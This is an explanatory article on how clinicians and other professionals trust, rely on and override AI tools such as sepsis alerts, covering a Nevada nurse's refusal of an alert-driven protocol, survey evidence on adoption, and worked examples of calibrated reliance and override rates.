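# Trust, professional identity and decision authority in the adoption of AI by clinicians and other professionals

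## What changes when AI makes judgments that professionals were trained to make?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does work that used to need a trained person's judgment. Software predicts which hospital patients will get worse, reads scans, grades essays, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and drafts decisions for officials to sign. Researchers study how far doctors, nurses, lecturers, lawyers, judges and social workers trust these systems, whether the systems unsettle their professional identity, and who has the authority to overrule a system or switch it off. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

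A dispute in a Nevada emergency department raises nearly all of these issues. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping out there when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs fast treatment. The hospital's protocol required intravenous fluids for flagged patients, and the charge nurse (the nurse running the shift) told Hart to start them. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. When he explained this, the charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid,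 according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

An earlier Associated Press account of the case, published by Euronews as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), differs in that the patient got a slow infusion of IV fluids, and it does not mention dopamine. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, so the story seems to rest mostly on Hart's word, including his belief that the standard dose could have endangered the patient's life.

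The charge nurse acted on the alert. Hart objected to the fluids, and he could have thought the alert was correct and still refused, because the standard treatment for sepsis can harm a dialysis patient who has it. Neither account reports whether the woman had sepsis. A protocol written by people turned the prediction about her illness into an instruction about her treatment.

Hart's finding at the bedside was enough to show the danger, but it took the physician's view to change the order. Part of the reason is legal. Nevada law excludes medical diagnosis and the prescription of treatment from professional nursing, except where a specific statute allows them, so Hart could not prescribe the dopamine, although he could decline to give the fluids.

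Hart could refuse to carry out the order, and the physician could replace it for this patient. But neither account describes anyone in the room who could change the alert or the protocol before the next dialysis patient arrived.

### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists have argued for decades about what separates a profession from other jobs. Paul Starr's definition, quoted in *The Medical Professionalism of Korean Physicians*, includes required training, discipline by colleagues, specialised technical knowledge, an orientation to service and a code of ethics. Eliot Freidson emphasised control. As *Same same but different* (Salloch, 2016) describes his work, specialised knowledge gives professionals the power to organise their own work and use discretion in doing it, whereas markets and bureaucracies operate on other principles.

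Three features of a profession matter most here: specialised training, a licence that gives legal authority to act, and personal accountability for how one uses that authority. Nevada's nursing law combines them. It declares nursing a "learned profession", reserves work that needs "substantial specialized judgment and skill" for registered nurses, and charges a state board with keeping out unqualified people and disciplining members of the profession. The American Nurses Association's *Provision 4*, part of its code of ethics, goes further on accountability. It treats technology as an adjunct to nurses' knowledge and skill and holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a system fails, although the association allows that an institution may sometimes share the responsibility.

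Salloch traces professionalism back to the medieval guilds, which kept up the quality of goods and also secured comfortable conditions and a good income for their members. One school of sociologists similarly sees the modern professions as monopolies that use talk of public service to protect their position. So when a profession insists that only its members can make a particular judgment, it may be protecting the client, itself, or both.

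Computers were used in professional work long before AI began making professional judgments. An electronic record stores the blood pressure that a nurse types in. A scoring tool such as the Modified Early Warning Score adds up points for abnormal vital signs, using rules that experts fixed in advance, and a nurse can redo the sum by hand and see which sign contributed most. Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026) left such scores out of its inventory of AI tools because they do not learn patterns from data. COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system at UC San Diego Health, is a learned model. It continuously examines more than 150 variables for each patient, according to Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026), and no one at a bedside could rework that by hand. It produces a conclusion about what is wrong with the patient, the kind that clinicians spend years learning to reach.

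The line between the two kinds of tool is not perfectly sharp, because a fixed score also contains the judgment of the experts who chose the points, and a hospital can attach a protocol to either kind. It is unclear which kind the St. Rose alert is. Scientific American describes it as AI, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists its developer as unknown.

The person who made a professional judgment used to be the one who was trained, licensed and accountable for it. Now the judgment can come from software that holds no licence and that no board can discipline, while the nurse who acts on it remains answerable. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to take up untested tools with no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The software may also have less information than the nurse. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley,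 told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, because much of what matters, such as how a patient walks or answers questions, never reaches the record.

### Trust, reliance and identity

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have serious consequences. An emergency physician who is willing to start antibiotics because of a sepsis flag trusts that flag. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output. A nurse who starts fluids because of the flag relies on it, whether or not he trusts it.

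The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour goes back at least to a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue that later researchers have too often ignored it. (XAI is explainable AI, which aims to make systems' workings understandable to people.) They compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the experimenters counted how often they went along with the machine. In the other, people worked with an algorithm for university admissions and then answered a survey about how they felt. The first experiment measured behaviour and the second an attitude, so their results do not answer the same question. A hospital that only surveys its nurses may expect them to use a tool that they will ignore. If it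 only logs their actions, it may conclude that they trust a tool when they are using it because they were told to.

Trust makes people more likely to rely on AI, but reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence, the risk of the task and an employer's rules. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, Scientific American reports, so he and his colleagues respond to alerts that they have trouble trusting. Kaiser says that it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". It also happens outside hospitals. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview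 study, rated AI's competence low but relied on it heavily because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trusting someone means accepting that they could betray you, and a machine cannot betray anyone. Scharowski and colleagues take this objection seriously but do not adopt it. The objection loses most of its force if trust means only a willingness to depend on something at some risk. Nurses plainly differ in how willing they are to depend on a given monitor, and a researcher can ask them about it. Whether that willingness matches how often the monitor is right is a separate question with its own measures.

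*Professional identity* is a person's sense of who they are as a member of a profession, including their expertise, autonomy and standing. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Health in California, said "I'm a WHY nurse" when describing her reaction to vague alerts from a new sensor. She has to know the reason for an alert before she acts on it, and she regards that as part of being a nurse. Hart made a similar point to the Associated Press about keeping his "thinking cap on", adding "that's why you're being paid as a nurse". *Advancing the status of nursing* ties identity to a unit's daily routines, to autonomy, and to the profession's standing relative to others. This helps to explain why a dispute over one bag of fluid can feel to a nurse like a challenge to the purpose of nursing. It does not show that identity drove Hart's refusal, for which he had a sufficient clinical reason.

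### Advice, delegation, overrides and stops

*Decision support* is software that advises a professional, who then decides. One example is a sepsis flag that a physician weighs against the patient's history before ordering anything. *Delegated action* is an action AI takes without a professional approving that particular case. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of one example, an alert that automatically summons a hospital's rapid response team to deteriorating patients. The alert replaces only the decision to call the team, which still decides what to do on arrival. A pilot project in Utah delegates more by having a chatbot renew prescriptions, and physician associations have opposed the removal of human oversight.

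Whether a tool counts as advice or delegation depends on the rules around it as much as on the software. St. Rose describes AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment, and the sepsis flag was formally advice. But with a protocol attached, a charge nurse enforcing it and an emergency under way, the flag worked much more like an order. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a longer version of the Associated Press story in Indianapolis Business Journal, describes hundreds of hospitals using similar programs that flag emergencies and trigger step-by-step care plans.

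An *override* is a professional's decision not to follow an AI output in one case. The physician who ordered dopamine for Hart's patient overrode the treatment the alert had prompted. *Stop authority* is the power to suspend, restrict or withdraw a deployed system for all cases. UC Davis Health used that power when it dropped BioButton, the chest-worn sensor that sent Beebe vague alerts, after a pilot of about a year. Beebe says nurses caught the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. The hospital says it dropped the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

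An override concerns one patient, and a fact about that patient can justify it. The catheter was all the evidence Hart needed. But his refusal changed neither the alert nor the protocol, and the next dialysis patient with low blood pressure could have had a nurse who did not check for a catheter, or who found one but gave in and followed the protocol. Stopping the system affects every later patient, including those it would have helped, so that decision requires evidence from many cases about how often the alert is wrong, for which patients, and what the staff would have caught without it. One bad outcome may be a reason to start that inquiry, but it rarely settles it. A hospital could also restrict the system without withdrawing it, for example by keeping the sepsis alert but excluding all dialysis patients from the automatic fluid protocol.

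The EU AI Act covers overriding an AI system's output and stopping the system in separate clauses. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's text on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". The next clause requires that they can interrupt the system itself, through a stop button or something similar. Authority over an institution's use of the system falls separately under Article 26, which requires the deploying organisation to suspend use in case of risk, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). These duties begin only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

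Professionals may also have the power to override AI without being safe in using it. In September 2026, California's governor vetoed a bill to protect clinicians who override AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

### Two meanings of "barrier"

Research on the adoption of AI often describes professionals' reluctance as a barrier. Arvai, Katonai and Mesko (2025), in *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, reviewed 32 studies and ranked negative attitudes on a scale from skepticism through reluctance, anxiety and resistance to fear. They wanted to understand what impedes the use of AI in practice, and proposed education, suitable legislation and clearer roles as remedies. These may be good ideas, but calling reluctance a barrier assumes that the tool is worth adopting. They define skepticism as a questioning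 stance that asks for evidence without strong emotion. That is the right response to a tool with no good evidence behind it, and training professionals out of it would be a mistake.

Some sepsis alerts seem to work, while others have disappointed. In a study of more than 6,200 patients with sepsis at UC San Diego, use of COMPOSER was associated with a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths, Ya Libnan reports. That would mean 83 deaths where 100 would otherwise be expected. It is unclear how much of the reduction the alert caused, but if it caused even half, more patients would die in a department that ignored COMPOSER out of general suspicion. Xi's summary links the alert that summons the rapid response team to fewer inpatient deaths, but also to more calls on the team, a drawback to weigh against the benefit. Reluctance to use tools like these is a barrier because it delays something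 useful.

Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold a sepsis model that many American hospitals adopted. Later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic's marketing had suggested, according to Scientific American. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs even better. When an alert is wrong often enough, a nurse who hesitates before acting on it is protecting patients. Beebe felt that her managers saw nurses who questioned BioButton as resistant to technology. The hospital later dropped the device.

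An alert that saves lives across an emergency department can still trigger the wrong treatment for a woman on dialysis, and a nurse can refuse that treatment without doubting the alert in general. But a professional's reluctance is not always wise. It may come from habit, or from the wish to protect a position that critics of the professions describe.

The share of staff who use a tool is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the tool is a success. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse had the idea for a program that predicts which patients will develop bedsores. Its adoption rate is high, which Robbie Freeman, who leads digital transformation there, attributes partly to the nurse's enthusiasm in training her colleagues. Her enthusiasm may be justified, but Mount Sinai would have to track how many patients develop bedsores to know.

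## How much do professionals use AI, and where do they hold back?

Most doctors in the United States now use AI at work. More than half of the physicians in the latest survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, use it every day, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of physicians picked at least one AI use from a list of 17 in January and February 2026. The press release from the American Medical Association (AMA), *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, put the share who use AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The extra nine percentage points are physicians who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The AMA did not offer that answer in 2023, so the fairer series is 38%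 in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Even these figures are not perfectly comparable, because the AMA lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to include people who had answered only part of the questionnaire.

*Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, surveyed 2,235 health workers at two large academic health systems. Only 10.6% used AI every day, while 65% used it less than once a month or described their use as rare.

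### Why the surveys disagree

The Stanford study came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered between September 2024 and February 2025, about a year before the AMA's respondents did. Only 14% of those who gave their job were physicians, and about a third of the others had administrative roles. Among the physicians, 24.9% used AI daily, compared with 8.1% of everyone else.

The surveys also define AI use differently. Chen and colleagues asked only about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and their headline figure is for daily users. The AMA's 72% includes doctors who use any kind of AI on its list, however rarely.

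An earlier Doximity report, *State of AI in Medicine 2026*, found that 47% of the physicians it surveyed in March and April 2025 used AI in their practice, and 64% of those users did so at least daily. That is about 30% of all the physicians surveyed, close to the 25% at Stanford and its partner a few months before. Most of the disagreement between the surveys therefore disappears when both count only doctors who use AI every day.

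By the winter of 2025–26, the same calculation gives about 47%. Some of that growth could come from who chose to answer. Doximity surveys its own members, provides them with AI tools, and warns that its findings may not hold for physicians in general. But usage records also show very fast growth. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how 950,000 American clinicians used OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. These records do not rely on anyone's memory, but they cover a single product that started with almost no users.

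The figures for nurses are much harder to reconcile. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a survey report on Nurse.org, found that 25% use AI tools at work. A survey of 2,240 American nurses by the hiring company Incredible Health found 44%, up from 15% a year before, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*. In *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that more than three quarters used AI, but only about 10% were heavy users. *Nurses' Perspectives on AI in Clinical Practice* (Lansdowne, Sperling and colleagues, 2026) found that most nurses in one large health system in the southeastern United States had little experience with AI.

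Part of the spread may come from nurses interpreting the question differently. In the Incredible Health survey, 65% used general chatbots and 34% used tools made for healthcare. A nurse who looks up a drug on ChatGPT during a shift could reasonably say that she uses AI, and also that she uses no AI tool from her employer.

Nurses probably use AI somewhat less than doctors do. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that, when asked the same question in 2026, 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses said they used generative AI at work every day, while 9% of doctors and 18% of nurses said they never did. Wolters Kluwer sells software to clinicians, so its figures may overstate how much both groups use AI, but this should affect the difference between them less. There is little evidence on pharmacists, radiographers or therapists, because the Stanford study put everyone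 except physicians into one group.

### Paperwork and judgment

Doctors use AI to write and summarise much more than they use it to diagnose. The AMA's figures show the share of physicians who had brought each use into their practice:

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
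| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Nurses show a similar split. In the Incredible Health survey, 37% used AI for charting and 13% for clinical decision support. Wolters Kluwer reports that 41% of doctors use AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions". This figure is not directly comparable with the AMA's 17%, because it includes routine drug-interaction checks and does not separate out the doctors who use AI to help diagnose patients.

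Caution explains some of the gap. About 71% of the health workers in the Stanford study trusted human experts more than AI to give a diagnosis, yet 54% trusted AI at least as much as experts to design a diet and exercise program. They were warier where a mistake would do more harm. Doximity similarly found that 87% of physicians were interested in using AI to search the literature, compared with 58% for interpreting images or test results. But 58% is still far more than the 17% in the AMA survey who use AI to help with diagnosis, so many doctors may not have a suitable tool. The same seems to be true of paperwork, since the AMA found that 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about documentation tools that only 28% were using.

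The line between paperwork and judgment is also less clear than the table suggests. When researchers sorted the questions that clinicians typed into OpenEvidence, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Anupam Jena, one of the Harvard researchers, explains in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) that a typical question describes a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do. Clinicians also often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are less able to check the answers. A doctor who seeks this kind of advice could truthfully tick "summaries of medical research" on a survey, so AI probably has a larger part in medical judgment than the survey figures for diagnosis imply. How large is unclear, because the records of questions do not show whether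 doctors followed the answers.

Surveys are likely to miss triage and early-warning tools for a different reason. A hospital switches these on for everyone, and staff respond to them whether or not they chose to use them. The charge nurse who enforced the sepsis protocol in Nevada might not have said she used AI.

### What professionals name as obstacles

Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues (2026), in *Prepared or Unprepared?*, asked 761 Nigerian health workers what stands in the way of AI in clinical practice. The barriers they named most often were lack of training (84.7%), poor infrastructure such as unreliable power and missing equipment (71.1%), the cost of the tools (61.0%) and fear of losing jobs to AI (60.6%). Just over half named ethical concerns and data privacy. Staff resistance to change was the least cited of the ten barriers, at 38.0%.

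In Doximity's survey of American doctors, 71% named the accuracy and reliability of AI's output as a concern, making it the top answer in every age group and all 15 specialties. Only 8% said their institution's process for deciding about AI was clear and they understood its policies. When the AMA asked doctors what would help them adopt AI, 88% rated it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and effectiveness, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Coverage under ordinary malpractice insurance and a good fit with the electronic record also ranked near the top. Recommendations from colleagues and leaders were rated less important.

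Some of this contrast is surely real, because a power cut is a more immediate problem for a radiographer than the software's error rate. But the ten barriers in the Nigerian ranking do not include inaccurate output, so accuracy could not have ranked first there. The two groups also want training equally, with 92.5% of the Nigerian respondents interested in it and 92% of those in the AMA survey wanting more. But only the Nigerian respondents could list a lack of training as a barrier, and most of them did.

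### Are trust and identity the main obstacles?

McKinsey argues that trust is the primary barrier for American nurses. In its 2026 survey, 33% named trust in the accuracy of AI's output as a concern, 18% named the lack of human interaction and 16% named data privacy. Lack of knowledge had fallen to sixth place with 22%, which is higher than the figure for lack of human interaction, a concern ranked above it. The percentages must therefore come from two different measures, perhaps each nurse's biggest concern and her top three. The same article suggests that nurses are willing enough to use AI and that the main constraint is probably that healthcare organisations have not built it into their work. Both claims could be partly true, but they call for different remedies.

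Doubts about accuracy can also be a fair judgment of a poor product, as with some of the sepsis alerts. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was trained mainly on artificial cases from a single cancer centre. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (Abd-Alrazaq, Solaiman and colleagues, 2025) reports that its advice was inconsistent with clinical standards and that it left the market. A survey would still have counted an oncologist who refused to use Watson as having a trust problem.

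The evidence that fear of replacement holds back use is weak. In Rabiu and colleagues' survey of 761 people in Nigeria, 60.6% called it a barrier, but people's own fear of replacement had almost no relation to their adoption scores (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The reported p-value of 0.18 does not fit a correlation of that size in a sample this large, so there may be an error or many missing answers, but the link is tiny either way. Trust had a much stronger correlation with adoption scores, at 0.56. However, the survey assessed attitudes and preparedness and did not record actual use, and people who say they trust AI will tend to say they favour adopting it.

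Within about two years, hundreds of thousands of clinicians took up OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers questions about treatment. It is free to licensed clinicians because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, and a doctor can start using it without waiting for a hospital to buy and install anything. Some researchers have modelled how a threat to professional identity, which covers more than keeping one's job, affects doctors' intention to use AI. But the uptake of OpenEvidence suggests that identity is not the main obstacle to use in general. If it were, doctors should have been slow to ask a machine about treatment, which is close to the centre of their expertise.

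That growth suggests that cost and access matter a lot, but doctors also have reasons to trust OpenEvidence. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, and a self-described AI skeptic, told The New York Times it reassured him that its answers draw only on peer-reviewed work. He started with factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". A doctor can also ignore OpenEvidence without anyone noticing. A hospital alert with a protocol attached limits a clinician's autonomy more, so identity may matter more there than these numbers suggest.

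Inconvenience also puts doctors off. *Physicians' attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care* (Negash, Gundlack et al., 2025) describes German focus groups held in 2022 and early 2023. One hospital physician reported ignoring many existing digital tools because "they simply take too much time". Having to move data between programs could be enough reason not to use a tool, and the physician added that this had nothing to do with AI. Another physician described neurophysiologist colleagues who feared that machines would drive them out of the operating room, but the discussion does not show whether those colleagues used AI any less.

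The surveys suggest that doubt about accuracy is a leading concern in the United States, and that training, infrastructure and cost are leading concerns in Nigeria. They provide little evidence that professional identity is the main obstacle in either country.

### What self-reported barriers cannot show

People often use AI despite the barriers they name. When Doximity asked physicians for their "greatest barriers or concerns", 71% chose accuracy, while 54% already used AI, so at least 25% of those surveyed did both. Concern about accuracy may have given these doctors a reason to check the output, but it had not kept them from using AI. Likewise, in the Nurse.org survey, 60% of the nurses who used AI tools said their employer had not trained them adequately.

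Some obstacles are also easier to admit to than others. A nurse may tick "lack of training" more readily than "fear of job displacement", because the first is a request to her employer and the second is an admission of fear. If she worries about losing standing, the survey may not list that at all. Surveys could therefore understate identity as an obstacle. They may also miss the people who hold back most. Rabiu and colleagues, for example, recruited through professional networks and social media, and they think that people who already knew about AI were overrepresented.

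A single survey can't show whether attitudes toward AI affect how much people use it, or the reverse. In the Stanford study, daily users were much more likely than occasional users to expect AI to make their work more enjoyable. The daily users may have started using it because they were hopeful, or become hopeful after it saved them time typing.

Researchers can only find out how much a barrier matters by removing it and seeing whether use changes. A hospital network could train staff at a randomly chosen half of its clinics first, then compare how often each half used the same tool. If use hardly differed, lack of training was probably not what had held people back, even if many of them had said it was.

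## What does it mean to trust an AI system the right amount?

If nurses followed an AI tool more often after training, their hospital still would not know whether patients were better off. The nurses might be following good advice they used to ignore, or bad advice they used to catch. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before hospitals had AI.

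In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of trusting automation the wrong amount. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that it biases people's decisions or they fail to monitor it. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that could have helped. They also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate part of a job without regard for how well people can do the rest. An example would be a hospital that requires nurses to answer every alert without asking how many they can handle.

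Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe cases of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. With overtrust, a person trusts the system more than its abilities justify, and with distrust, less. They argue that calibrated trust avoids both errors. But a person whose trust is well calibrated on average can still badly misjudge the system in particular cases. Suppose an alert is right 80% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time for the fifth of patients who are on dialysis and 95% for the rest. A nurse who treats every alert as 80% reliable is a little too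 wary with most patients and far too trusting with dialysis patients.

Lee and See therefore add *specificity*, meaning that trust should differ between a system's functions and change with the situation. Calibrated trust in this fuller sense rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in each case.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that when an AI system's errors are random, nobody can pick out the bad advice. The best policy is then to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the machine. Judging case by case helps when the errors follow a pattern that a person can learn, as would happen if an alert regularly misread dialysis patients.

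### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having a person answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at the start. If a physician and an AI both say pneumonia at the start, no one can tell from her final diagnosis whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps their original answer, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who scored 1 on both would accept every good correction and reject every bad one. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this in practice.

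An older method ignores people's first answers and counts how often they end up agreeing with correct advice and how often they end up rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older method, ten used Schemmer's, and two used a scheme that classifies the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or detrimental.

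### When does the pair beat the AI?

Suppose a clinician and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The clinician then sees the AI's answers and can change her own. Her relative AI reliance is 0.5 and her relative self-reliance is 0.6, and she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Before she sees the AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
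|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

The clinician alone would get 70 right and the AI alone 80. Together they get 76, which is more than she would get alone but fewer than the AI would.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Call her relative AI reliance *a* and her relative self-reliance *s*. The pair gets 60 + 20*a* + 10*s* cases right, and the AI alone gets 60 + 20. The pair therefore beats the AI only when

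10*s* > 20(1 − *a*).

The left side is the number of AI mistakes she corrects, and the right side is the number of correct AI answers she rejects. She corrects 6 and rejects 10, so the pair gets 4 fewer cases right than the AI alone. The same condition applies to any mix of cases if the 10 in it becomes the number that only the clinician gets right and the 20 becomes the number that only the AI gets right.

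If her self-reliance stayed at 0.6, her AI reliance would have to rise above 0.7 for the pair to beat the AI. If her AI reliance stayed at 0.5, even perfect self-reliance would only bring the pair level with the AI at 80. Training her to spot the AI's mistakes would not be enough, because she would still reject half of its useful corrections. The pair could reach at most 90, because choosing whom to believe doesn't help when both are wrong.

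Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one working alone. This clinician does not meet that standard. The standard makes sense if a hospital could let the AI decide by itself. If the law forbids that, or nobody has tested the AI unsupervised, the realistic alternative is the clinician working alone, and compared with that, using the AI gets six more patients the right answer.

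The older method would overstate how well she takes advice. She ends up agreeing with the AI in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right, or 88%, but in 60 of those 70 she already had the right answer. She took the AI's advice in only 10 of the 20 cases where she needed it.

Improving one of Schemmer's measures can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. The estimates were imprecise, with plausible effects ranging from almost none to large. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many cases only the AI gets right and how many only the human does. For the clinician above, those numbers are 20 and 10, so a point of AI reliance is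 worth two points of self-reliance. With a weaker AI, a point of self-reliance could be worth more.

### Why dismissing most alerts can be correct

How far to trust an alert depends as much on the rarity of the condition as on the quality of the software. Suppose a sepsis alert monitors 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have sepsis. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of patients with sepsis, and its specificity is 90%, meaning that 90% of patients without sepsis trigger no alert.

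The system flags 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 95 of the 950 without it, so only 40 of its 135 alerts, or about 30%, are true. A nurse who concluded that 95 of the flagged patients did not have sepsis could be right about all of them.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare a condition is when they balance false alarms against missed cases. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, a much larger share of the same system's alerts would be true, about 67%. A nurse who moved between the two wards should trust the alerts more where sepsis is more common, even though the software is the same.

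She should also trust its silence more than its alarms. It stays silent for 865 of the 1,000 patients, and 855 of them do not have sepsis, so its silence is right about 99% of the time. A survey that asked her to rate her trust in "the sepsis tool" from one to seven would be asking for a single answer to two different questions. (The silence is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who declared all 1,000 patients free of sepsis would be right 95% of the time.)

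Even though most alerts are false, clinicians have good reason to check them, because a flagged patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, six times the average. If examining the patient doesn't show whether they have sepsis, the right action depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Treating all 135 flagged patients would mean 95 unnecessary treatments, and treating none would mean 40 untreated cases of sepsis. Treating them all is therefore better if missing a case does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as treating someone needlessly. That may well be true for most patients, but for a patient on dialysis, a large volume of fluid could be dangerous enough to make treatment the worse choice.

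### What an override rate hides

A hospital can easily find from its records that nurses dismiss 70% of sepsis alerts, but it can't tell from that rate whether they dismissed the right ones. The nurse in the example who dismissed only the 95 false alerts has that rate and treats every flagged patient who has sepsis. A nurse who dismissed all 40 true alerts and 55 of the false ones has the same rate but treats none of those patients.

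The same problem affects the clinician with 100 patients. She overrode the AI in 16 cases and was right in 6 of them. If those 16 had included all 10 cases that only she got right, the pair would have got 84 cases right, more than the AI alone. If they had included none of the 10, the pair would have got 64 right, fewer than she would have alone.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how accuracy depends on reliance in yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, the final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if she rejects exactly the wrong recommendations, and 40% if every recommendation she rejects is correct. If she cannot tell good recommendations from bad and rejects 30% of them at random, she should expect 58%, which is worse than the 70% she would get by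 accepting them all.

An override rate is more informative when the AI's accuracy is known. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who rejects 20% or more of its recommendations cannot be more accurate than the AI. Even if she catches all its mistakes, which make up 10% of the recommendations, she must also reject at least as many correct ones. But a lower rate does not show that she is doing well, because she could still be rejecting correct recommendations and accepting mistakes. To tell whether she trusts the AI too much or too little, someone also has to check which of her overrides were right.

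Schemmer's two measures would help, but few hospitals could calculate them from their records. They require the answer the clinician gave before seeing the AI's, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include this step. Asking clinicians to answer first also changes the decision, because people may cling to an answer they have already given.

Override records may not show whether a clinician partly relied on the AI. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object to experiments that make clinicians accept or reject a whole recommendation. In practice, clinicians may follow part of it, or respond to a wrong diagnosis by ordering a test that turns out to be useful. If a physician reads a sepsis alert and orders a blood test but withholds the recommended fluids, she has relied on the alert to some extent, yet a system that logs only whether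 she gave the fluids would record that she rejected it.

### Why trust, reliance and accuracy need separate measures

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on about 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone received advice from an AI, and half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. But relative AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed. Final accuracy was 54% without highlights and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed a probable change in how people used the advice.

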